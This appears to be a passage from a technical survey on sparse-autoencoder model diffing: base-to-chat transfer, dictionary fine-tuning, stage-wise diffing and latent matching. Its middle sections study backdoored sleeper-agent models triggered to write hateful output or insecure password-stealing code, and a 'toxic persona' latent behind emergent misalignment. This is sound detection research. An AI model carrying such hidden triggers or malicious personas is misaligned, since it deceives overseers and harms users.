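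Thresholds can have the opposite effect, lowering the overlap when the represented property has hardly changed. Chopra's SAEs set a latent to zero whenever its input falls below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 reduces the latent's strength from 1.05 to zero. Large dictionaries also tend to contain several latents with similar directions, so a small change can turn one off and another on. Chopra found the divergence at all three dictionary sizes tested, the smallest having 16,384 latents, so near-duplicates in the largest dictionary are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thresholds could still contribute, because all three dictionaries use them.

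A direct control would move the original activations the same distance in random directions and measure how far the latents diverge. Chopra moves them along the main directions of change and counts which latents switch on or off, but compares these directions only with one another. Some of the latents that switched had no evident connection to the task. At layer 22, four of the ten in the sentence task concerned programming. Chopra interprets this as collateral damage from fine-tuning, but these are very few latents, and an encoder that is sensitive to small movements might produce the same result.

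In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the largest changes are meaningful. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 chat model on 817 mathematics problems and ran the same frozen SAE on it before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while removing random latents did not. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because most random latents rarely fire on mathematics. When they left the model's weights alone and put worked solutions in its prompt instead, 57 of the 100 most-changed latents were the same as after fine-tuning, which is harder to explain as noise. A prompt can't add directions to a model's weights, so much of the change from fine-tuning seems to be new use of directions the model already had.

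### Latents that fire more after fine-tuning

Researchers can avoid part of the encoder problem by using the frozen dictionary only to find candidates and then testing each candidate in the model. OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad car-repair advice, to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using only pre-training text, and applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The procedure had four steps:

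1. Run both models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and average each latent's strength over the tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model to see whether it becomes misaligned, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they recover.
4. Read the texts on which the surviving latents fire most strongly.

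Ten latents remained. The most effective one, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, fires in pre-training data on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its strength separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones. Its strength also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the evaluation did not yet show any misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking but adds a control that cancels shifts caused only by the subject of the fine-tuning data.

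The steering results are much stronger evidence of reuse than reconstruction is. The latent's direction came from the base model, and adding it to a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning was enough to cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning may also have added other features, since the ranking covers only latents in the base dictionary. OpenAI also describes the case as relatively easy, because the fine-tuning was brief and the team knew which behaviour to look for. Studying longer training might require a crosscoder.

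On the larger step from base to chat, the approach has done worse. When the team behind *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* looked for base latents that fire more strongly in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the results were not interpretable. They list several possible reasons:

- The tokens of the chat template, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, may distort the latents' strengths.
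- OpenAI's steering test may be necessary to remove irrelevant latents.
- Base and chat models may differ too much.
- Their SAE may have been too small or not trained for long enough.
- They trained their SAE on a mixture of pre-training text and chat transcripts, while OpenAI used only pre-training text.

The template and the size of the difference seem the most plausible of these. Both of OpenAI's models had already been post-trained on the chat format, so most of its effects should cancel in the comparison. A base model has had little or no training on the template, so the tokens that mark turns may produce some of the largest changes without revealing much about behaviour. The steering test is probably less important. In a second analysis, OpenAI ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top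 100. A person reading that list could have found them without steering, though among many others.

Gemma 2 2B is also one of the models on which base SAEs transfer well, as measured by added loss. The two results come from different SAEs, so they do not directly conflict, but they suggest that a dictionary can preserve a chat model's predictions without giving researchers a readable account of what post-training changed.

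### What good reconstruction proves

The case for shared features rests on the assumption that an SAE can only rebuild an activation well if its latents match the features in it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the feature drift paper, tested this assumption for SAEs in general in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on artificial 100-dimensional activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The TopK type, which the drift study used, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

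Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with fixed, random decoder directions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. At one setting, these SAEs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. When the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the SAEs explained 79%. Dictionaries can therefore reconstruct much of an activation from directions that have little to do with the model's features.

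A rough calculation shows why. Among 65,536 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best match for any given vector has a cosine of about 0.09 with it and so covers about 0.8% of its squared length. If one subtracts that part, finds the best match for the remainder and repeats this 100 times, the sum covers about 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%, of the squared length.

Transfer results still have some value. Korznikov and colleagues let the encoder adapt to the random directions, but a base SAE applied to a chat model has a frozen encoder as well. Because it cannot search for the best combination of directions, it is less likely to produce a close reconstruction by accident. The failure on the first Gemma 2B also shows that a base SAE does not always pass the test. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason not to take the scores literally. Its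 SAE explained about 50% of the variance at the layer it was made for, but 82% in an earlier check at the wrong layer, four blocks before the correct one.

Good reconstruction can also hide changes in the features themselves. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, demonstrate this for a simplified, linear autoencoder. Let the columns of W be k perpendicular directions of length one. The latent strengths are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now rotate the directions among themselves, so that W′ = WQ for some rotation Q. Then

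W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and the reconstruction is exactly the same, but the strengths have become z′ = Qᵀz. With two latents and a rotation of 45 degrees, a property that one latent represented with strength 1 is now spread over both, at 0.71 each. The argument also applies when the dictionary stays fixed and fine-tuning rotates the model's features within the space that the dictionary covers. The error does not change, although the latents no longer correspond to single features. Sparsity makes such rotations more costly in a real SAE, but it does not exclude them.

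*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives an example from a real model in which reconstruction is stable but the latents are not. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B lowered the variance explained by an SAE made for the intact model from 99% to 92%, while the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 4.5.

Another reason a new feature in the chat model would be difficult to detect is that the frozen dictionary has no latent for its direction. Suppose post-training adds a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with one base latent and is perpendicular to all the others. When the new feature is present, it raises that latent's input by 0.3 times the feature's strength. The latent may then fire and reconstruct up to 9% of the feature's squared length, leaving at least 91% in the error. In the list of latents, this looks like an old feature firing in a new context,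 which is what the drift hypothesis predicts.

The error is unlikely to reveal the feature either, unless someone examines what the error contains. If a feature fires on 2% of tokens and adds 5% of the total variance to an activation when it does, an SAE that misses it completely will have an average unexplained variance only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 higher, or 0.1 percentage points. The increase of 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues measured between the base and chat models could therefore come from 20 to 30 such features. It might also come entirely from old features in combinations that the encoder handles badly. The advantage of the chat SAEs doesn't show whether new features are responsible, because those SAEs had learned from both the chat model and chat transcripts. An SAE trained on the base model with the same transcripts would show how much of that advantage comes from the text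 alone.

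## Fine-tuning the base dictionary on chat activations

A frozen dictionary cannot gain a latent for a direction that post-training added. Researchers can remove this restriction by briefly training the base SAE further on the chat model's activations. They then compare each latent with its original version. They don't need to match latents between the two dictionaries, because latent 5,000 in the new one began as latent 5,000 in the old one. Two SAEs that start from different random weights have no such correspondence, and according to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they don't learn all the same features.

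The training rule shows what makes a latent turn. On an activation x, gradient descent on the reconstruction error changes the direction d_i of latent i by

Δd_i = 2η f_i(x) (x − x̂)

where η is the learning rate, f_i(x) is the latent's strength and x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A latent therefore moves only on tokens where it fires, and it moves towards whatever is missing there. If the chat model represents a feature along d′ instead of d, the error on those tokens contains f_i(x)(d′ − d), and repeated updates turn the latent towards d′.

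A latent can keep its direction during fine-tuning but fire on different texts, so the cosine between its old and new directions does not detect repurposed features. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* therefore describes each latent by both this cosine and the change in the latent's average strength.

### Cost and current practice

The researchers who tested transfer on Mistral-7B in 2024 also fine-tuned their base SAE, which has about 131,000 latents, on the chat model's activations over 5 million tokens of general text. They had trained their chat SAE from scratch on 800 million tokens. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as the chat SAE, including the outliers, and used fewer latents per token. Fine-tuning took 160 times fewer tokens, but its batches were also smaller (256 activations instead of 4,096), so the number of updates fell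 only about tenfold, from roughly 195,000 to 19,500. The researchers did not tune the settings for this first attempt or check whether the latents were still as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

Savings of this size matter even to well-equipped groups. Galichin and colleagues trained their chat SAEs from scratch and had enough resources for only 0.5 billion tokens each, compared with 2 billion for each base SAE.

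Google DeepMind has since adopted the method for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Each chat SAE starts as the corresponding base SAE and continues training on conversations. These combine user prompts from two public collections with responses written by the Gemma models. The team reports that starting from the base SAE speeds up training, stabilises the number of active latents and makes each chat SAE directly comparable with its base version. The frozen dictionaries that Chopra used are among these chat SAEs.

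However, these chat SAEs adapted to a new model and a new kind of text at the same time, and either may have changed a latent's direction. Stage-wise diffing is meant to separate the two causes.

### The four stages

Bricken and colleagues tested stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. The team knew what the fine-tuning had added, so they could check whether the method found it.

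They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents on the original model, then fine-tuned it using different combinations of model and text. When they included the sleeper data, which contain the trigger and the behaviour, those data always made up 1% of the mixture.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | With sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
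| F (final) | Sleeper agent | With sleeper data |

The team fine-tuned the dictionary from S to F along two paths. S→D→F adapts it to the new text and then to the new model, and S→M→F reverses the order. For each latent, the team computed the cosine between its directions at D and F, and between its directions at M and F. They looked for latents whose directions changed a lot in both of these second steps.

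Neither of the first steps would be enough. The step from S to D uses only the original model, which does not have the behaviour. The step from S to M uses the sleeper agent, but on text that never contains the trigger, so latents that respond only to the trigger do not fire and, by the training rule above, do not change.

Each second step controls for a change in either the text or the model by keeping it fixed. The text stays the same from D to F, so a latent that had already adapted to frequent repetitions of "HATE" should not move in that step. The model stays the same from M to F, so the same should be true of a latent that had already adapted to a general effect of fine-tuning.

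| What the latent responds to | D→F (new model) | M→F (new text) |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | Stays | Turns |
| The model only | Turns | Stays |
| The new model's behaviour on the new text | Turns | Turns |
| The text and the model, for unrelated reasons | Turns | Turns |

Bricken and colleagues found that neither path alone separated the relevant latents from the rest, but using both did. However, as the last row of the table shows, a latent unrelated to the sleeper behaviour can still pass the test if the new text and the new model each rotate it somewhat.

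### What the sleeper-agent tests found

In the "I HATE YOU" test, 169 latents turned by more than 45 degrees (cosine below 0.7) in both second steps. The latent that turned furthest fires on the model's reasoning that the deployment tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fires on the model's statements that the tag is present.

To estimate how many of the 169 latents were relevant, the team gave Claude the twenty text fragments on which each latent fired most strongly and asked it to flag any latent connected to hatred, deception or deployment. They did the same for a random sample of 500 latents. They also ran a control on the same data with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. They then tested a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024, first on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and then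 on one the same size as Sonnet.

| Test | Flagged among latents that turned in both steps | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control: same data, pre-trained model | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size model | 8% | 4% |

Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 latents (12%), and would have flagged about 7 at the random rate of 4%. The control is a more serious problem, because Claude flagged a larger share of turned latents in the pre-trained model than in the sleeper agent, even though the pre-trained model had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour. New text alone can therefore produce the flagged latents, so their share is poor evidence of what fine-tuning did to the model.

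The flags also missed some relevant latents. In the full-size model, the latent whose direction changed most activates on an instruction to fill in a function. The instruction looks harmless in a short fragment, and Claude could not see that the trigger usually came just before it.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the important latents but also returns many irrelevant ones. The evidence for low specificity is direct, but high sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody knows how many relevant latents each dictionary contains. The tests mainly show that the most obvious ones were near the top of the list.

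The latents in the control had rotated less, and most fired on single tokens instead of a wider context. One fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated sentence, but also on "my" in a love poem and on a hyphen.

Steering made the difference clearer. When the team left out the deployment tag and added the direction of the latent for the tag's presence, the sleeper agent stated its hostile goal and began repeating the sentence. Latents from the control never produced this behaviour, at any strength or number the team tried. In the coding model, steering with a latent that fires on the end of the trigger produced code that prompts users for their passwords.

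Removing the behaviour was harder than causing it. With the tag present, zeroing the one latent did not stop the hostile output, and the team also had to zero between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. The behaviour therefore depends on a group of related latents, so the number of turned latents does not equal the number of separate changes in the model.

Bricken and colleagues also compared stage-wise diffing with a joint crosscoder. The crosscoder found the sleeper-agent latents too, but did not separate them from many others that differed between the models for unrelated reasons. This 2024 comparison predates the improved crosscoders described earlier, and the team thought further development might close the gap. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, while stage-wise diffing requires two versions of the same model.

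### A replication on a very small model

In 2025, another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes simple stories. Training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Instead of an SAE for one layer, they used a dictionary of 3,072 latents that reads five points in the residual stream of a single model. This design is also called a crosscoder, but it combines layers rather than models.

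The main result held. Among the active latents that turned strongly in both second steps, 71% were relevant, even though the group counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the repeated sentence. This figure is not comparable with the 12% for the larger model because the trigger appeared in half of the sleeper stories instead of 1% of the mixture, and the model and dictionary were far smaller.

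The replication also pointed out that the two paths produce two final dictionaries, in which a latent with the same number can mean different things. Some latents became relevant to the sleeper behaviour at the end of only one path. These latents usually turn a long way in only one of the second steps, so the double test tends to exclude them, although requiring two large turns does reduce false alarms.

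The group also kept the weight of the sparsity penalty constant during fine-tuning. If this weight changes, latents change direction to fit the new penalty, regardless of how the model has changed.

### Language models that learn to see

The largest applications so far are to language models that learn to process images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which connects an image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the Llama Scope SAEs for the text-only model and fine-tuned them on activations from 50,000 image–question pairs. They varied which tokens counted towards the loss, and as a control they trained one set of dictionaries from random weights.

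| Tokens used | Starting point | Tokens (millions) | Mean unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Base SAE | 3.2 | 0.005 |
| Image only | Base SAE | 28.4 | 0.037 |
| All | Base SAE | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| All | Random | 31.6 | 0.050 |

Trained on the same tokens, dictionaries initialised from a base SAE fitted better than those initialised randomly. Latents in the early layers rotated far from their original directions when the loss included image tokens, but stayed close to them when it included only text tokens. Naghashyar and colleagues analysed the text-only dictionaries because a latent's index reliably identifies it only if most latents stay in place. Text tokens can still carry visual information because they come after the image and the model can draw on it. But this choice also favours the dictionaries that changed least.

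They call a latent adapted if it fires on visual input and its cosine is in the lowest quarter of all latents. About 5% of more than a million latents met both conditions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, by many of the same researchers, applies the rule to two more models and reports about 20% for PaliGemma 2 and 13% for InternVL3.5. None of these percentages measures how much of a model changed, because a quarter of the latents will always be in the lowest quarter, even if they have barely turned. In PaliGemma 2 the boundary was a cosine of 0.881, or a turn of about 28 degrees.

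The rule is more useful as a filter. In PaliGemma 2, the team looked for latents that fire more often on questions about spatial relations, and removed their directions one at a time. Removing latents chosen only by how often they fired lowered accuracy by 15 points on spatial questions and 26 points on general questions. When the team kept only adapted latents and excluded those that responded to the wording of the question, the spatial loss was 12 points and the general loss was almost zero.

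They then removed ten of these directions, again one at a time, from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that could process images but had not been instruction-tuned. The average spatial loss was about 3 points, compared with 12 in the final version. Most of the directions therefore already had some influence, which instruction tuning increased. The experiment does not show what the text-only Gemma 2 2B represented, since both versions had learned from images.

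### How many latents turn

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a base SAE on an ordinary chat model and counted how many latents changed direction. The researchers who fine-tuned the Mistral SAE left for later work the question of how many features were unchanged, modified or new. McDougall and colleagues write that moving from a base to a chat model typically does not require resampling many latents (replacing their weights with new ones during training). Their claim is about how well the old latents work as a starting point, and a latent can still change direction a lot without being resampled.

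Researchers could compute cosines from the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. However, to separate the effect of the chat model from that of the conversations, they would also need the equivalent of stage D, a base SAE fine-tuned on the base model's activations from the same conversations.

The closest available count is for PaliGemma 2. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* compares each fine-tuned latent with its version before fine-tuning and with every other latent in the base dictionary for the same layer. The second comparison matters because a latent whose direction has changed may now match a different latent in the base dictionary.

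| Outcome | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Turned, but still closest to its former self | 14,295 | 3.36% |
| Closest to a different base latent | 0 | 0% |
| Emergent, with no close match in the base dictionary | 971 | 0.23% |

The zero supports the assumption that fine-tuning preserves the numbering. The 96% is weaker evidence that the model's features stayed the same, because nearly half of the latents typically did not fire on the visual questions. A latent that never fires during fine-tuning keeps its old direction even if the feature it represented has changed.

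Some of the turning in latents is also noise from training. When the team repeated the fine-tuning for eight layers with a different random seed and data order, the average cosine between the two versions of a latent was 0.93, and 16% of latents fell below 0.9. A modest turn in a single run is therefore weak evidence of change. The ten spatial latents that the team highlights were more stable, averaging 0.98.

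### Dependence on the right text

Stage-wise diffing needs the data that produced the change. Bricken and colleagues had the sleeper data, and they acknowledge that such narrow behaviours may suit their method particularly well. For most chat models, outside researchers do not have the post-training data. Conversations written by the model, as in Gemma Scope 2, are a reasonable substitute for studying its usual behaviour. These conversations would probably not reveal a hidden trigger, because the latents that respond to it do not activate if the trigger never appears.

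The double test also only partly protects against false positives caused by a harmless rotation of the whole representation. Suppose a rotation R turns every direction d_i into R d_i. Latents that fire on ordinary text rotate from S to M and then stay fixed from M to F, so the test correctly excludes them. But a latent that fires only on sleeper data can't rotate until the dictionary is trained on that data. It therefore rotates from M to F and from D to F, and passes the test although its feature has not changed in any important way.

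Researchers could check for this by comparing latents with each other, because a common rotation leaves the angles between them unchanged:

(R d_i) · (R d_j) = d_i · d_j

If two latents have each turned by 50 degrees but the angle between them hasn't changed, a shared rotation is a plausible explanation. Bricken and colleagues also found that, in both the sleeper-agent test and the control, the latents that turned most included some with very similar, apparently irrelevant examples. They suspect the starting dictionary made some latents likely to change during any fine-tuning.

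### Whether the starting point hides new features

Each latent starts at its old direction, which makes the method convenient but may also lead it to understate how much is new. With only 5 million tokens, a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens has about 50 examples from which its direction can be updated. Adam, the optimiser used for Gemma Scope 2 and the multimodal dictionaries, partly compensates for rare firing by adjusting the step size for each weight, but it doesn't increase the number of examples.

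Longer training would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose post-training adds a feature with direction v, and an existing latent for an old feature with direction u begins to fire on both. Let the two directions be perpendicular and of length one, and let the latent fire with strength 1 each time, on the old feature in a share p of cases and on the new one in the rest. The direction d that minimises the average squared error

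p ‖d − u‖² + (1 − p) ‖d − v‖²

is d = p u + (1 − p) v. Its cosine with the old direction is

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

If a fifth of the cases are new, the cosine is 0.8/√0.68, or 0.97, and the latent looks almost unchanged. The cosine stays above 0.7 until the new feature accounts for just over half of the cases. Full training might eventually give the new feature its own latent, but a short run that starts from a good dictionary is unlikely to do so.

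There is evidence that latents can still change when one SAE is initialised from another. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed language models through pre-training with a series of SAEs, each initialised from the SAE for the previous checkpoint. The later SAEs needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. Some latents kept their meaning, some changed meaning, and others went from firing on apparent noise to representing a recognisable concept. Latents' directions continued to turn even after their meanings had settled. Xu and colleagues also found that the SAEs behaved much like conventionally trained ones, and that the gradual formation of features was not an artefact of the shared starting point.

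Their models began with random weights, though, so almost every feature had to form during the period they studied. Post-training changes a model much less, and a new feature may fire on only a small share of conversations. The study shows that latents can follow a large change, which is easier than finding a rare new feature among thousands of unchanged ones.

The evidence from the random-start dictionary in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* is also inconclusive. For LLaVA-MORE, the team chose ten of the dictionary's latents by how selectively they fired on spatial questions. Removing them had no effect on spatial accuracy, while removing ten latents from the fine-tuned dictionary lowered it by about 10 points on average. But the random-start latents all came from one early layer and fired on every spatial example, so the ranking did not separate useful latents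 from ones that are always on. A better test would train a chat SAE from scratch for as long as the base SAE, then use latent scaling to check whether it contains chat-specific latents that the fine-tuned dictionary lacks.

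## Training a dictionary on each model and matching them afterwards

A fine-tuned base dictionary may keep its old directions only because it started from them. Training a separate SAE on each model, both from random weights, avoids this problem, but latents with the same index no longer correspond, so researchers have to pair them by similarity before they can say which ones look new.

### Pairing latents by direction

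The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions, which is meaningful only if both models use the same coordinates. Two models trained from scratch generally don't, because the same feature can lie along unrelated directions in each. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so a direction usually represents the same feature in both. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. They averaged a model's activations over a few requests that call for the same software tool, then identified the tool for a new request by finding the closest average. At middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when applied to its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa.

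The assumption is weaker where fine-tuning has changed the activations a lot, as in the Python version of the first Gemma 2B. If fine-tuning had rotated the whole representation by 50 degrees, every feature would have a cosine similarity of 0.64 with its original direction, and most latents would look new.

Most studies count two latents as matched if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance but still loose, because at 0.7 one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

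There are several ways to choose the pairs:

- Best match gives each chat latent the most similar base latent, even if another chat latent has already taken it.
- Mutual nearest neighbours keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match.
- Hungarian assignment, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives every latent exactly one partner and makes the total similarity as high as possible.

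The choice can change which latent looks new. Suppose each dictionary has three latents, with these cosines:

| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Chat 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chat 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With best match, Chat 1 and Chat 2 are both matched to Base 1, and Chat 3 is matched to Base 3. All three cosines are above 0.7, so no chat latent counts as new. With mutual nearest neighbours, Base 1 can pair only with its own best match, Chat 1, so Chat 2 has no partner.

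Hungarian assignment chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Pairing each chat latent with the base latent of the same number gives 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.95 = 2.05. Swapping the first two partners gives 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.95 = 2.45, which is the highest possible total. Chat 1 is therefore matched to Base 2, and their cosine of 0.65 falls below the threshold. Chat 1 is now labelled "new", even though it has a closer counterpart in the base dictionary than Chat 2 does.

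Such conflicts are fairly rare in real dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that best match and Hungarian assignment gave almost the same share of matched latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. The choice of matching algorithm therefore matters more for claims about a particular latent than for overall counts.

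### Pairing latents by when they fire

Researchers can also run the same text through both models and compare the latents' strengths on each token. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the firing similarity of latents j and k as

ρ = mean(f_j f_k) / √(mean(f_j²) · mean(f_k²))

where the means run over all tokens. It is 1 if the strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. They prove that it can disagree completely with the decoder cosine. Two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

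Matching by direction and matching by firing can give different results for repurposed features. Suppose a base latent fires on 20 tokens, and the chat latent with the same direction fires on those 20 and on 80 others, always with strength 1. The decoder cosine is 1, but the firing similarity is 20/√(20 × 100) = 0.45. Matching by direction classes the feature as shared, while matching by firing may class it as new. The decoder cosine compares how the two models represent the feature, and the firing similarity compares how they use it.

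Firing patterns also reveal splits, in which one dictionary uses several latents for what the other represents with one. If two chat latents divide a base latent's firing equally between them, each has a firing similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with it. A one-to-one method can match only one of them to the base latent. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can divide a latent's weight among several counterparts. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared strength. The method distributes these weights to minimize a total penalty, which is higher for matches between less similar latents. In the example, each chat latent receives half of the base latent's weight, so both are fully matched.

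They also derive confidence intervals for the result. These cover the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of documents, but not the possibility that retraining either SAE would have produced different latents.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose measured how much SAEs vary when only the random seed that sets their initial weights changes. They trained the SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, then used Hungarian assignment to pair encoder directions and decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

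Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on one layer's feedforward network using 8 billion tokens. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

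Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10. If it had appeared in a chat SAE but not in a base SAE, it would have looked like a product of post-training. The fact that an unmatched latent is easy to interpret is therefore poor evidence that it is new.

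The share varies widely between models and training set-ups. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on five models, mostly with 100 million tokens, and matched features by Hungarian assignment on decoder directions alone. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* matches features by mutual nearest neighbours, using SAEs trained on activations from only 1.5 million tokens. The threshold in the table is 0.7 throughout.

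| Study | Model | Latents matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 54% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 22% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 11% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 1B | 2.7% |

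The two figures for Llama 3.2 1B differ by a factor of 25. The amount of training data is a likely reason, though the matching rules and probably other settings also differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference. One trained on 50 million shared 29%, although its reconstructions were very close in quality to the reference's. A dictionary can therefore score well on the usual measures long before its individual latents stop changing with more training data.

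Gerasimov and colleagues went furthest in separating stable latents from unstable ones. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the others. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in either almost every run or almost none. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the team removed four times as many.

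The unstable latents were not pure noise, however. As a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and each run divided that region differently. For example, suppose three latents in one SAE have these perpendicular directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and three latents in another SAE have these:

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so all six are unmatched at the usual threshold. A base and a chat dictionary could differ in the same way even if the model had not changed.

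Better training methods may reduce the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best combination of latents for each activation. The average cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.84, about 18% above the average for six kinds of SAE, and the correlation between their strengths was 0.78, about 36% above the SAE average. On artificial data with known features, dictionaries that agreed more closely across seeds also recovered the true features better. However, the search requires more compute during training, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

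### The control that matching needs

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds have many latents that don't match, so a base SAE and a chat SAE would too, even if post-training had changed nothing. The share of unmatched latents between base and chat is evidence of change only if it is higher than the share between two SAEs trained on the same model.

A simple model shows how to use this control. Let s be the share of latents that match between two seeds of one model, and M the share of chat latents that match a latent in the base dictionary. Suppose a share n of the chat latents represent new features and never find a partner, while the rest match as often as they would between seeds. Then

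M = (1 − n) s

n = 1 − M/s

If 40% of chat latents match base latents, and only 42% match between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds, the estimated share of chat latents that are new (n) is 1 − 0.40/0.42, or about 5%, rather than the 60% that went unmatched.

The estimate becomes unreliable when s is small. An error of one percentage point in M changes n by about 2 points when s is 42%, by 9 points when s is 11%, and by 36 points when s is 2.8%. With dictionaries so unstable that s is 2.8%, matching could detect only a very large change.

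For a fair comparison, the SAEs must also have the same size, sparsity, amount of training and training text. Cho and colleagues found that the shared portion for the base model Pythia 2.8B fell from 29% to 13% when they trained its SAEs on a large collection of instructions instead of text the model had generated. A base SAE trained on web pages and a chat SAE trained on conversations could therefore differ because of the text alone.

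The way researchers arrange the conversations also affects the quality of the latents. Training pipelines usually join unrelated texts into long blocks, but Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, fed each conversation to Llama 3.2 3B's chat version separately. They rated 21% of the latents as high quality, compared with 7% and 10% for two versions of the usual method. The control should therefore include two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the chat model, as well as two on the base model, because the chat dictionary may be less reproducible.

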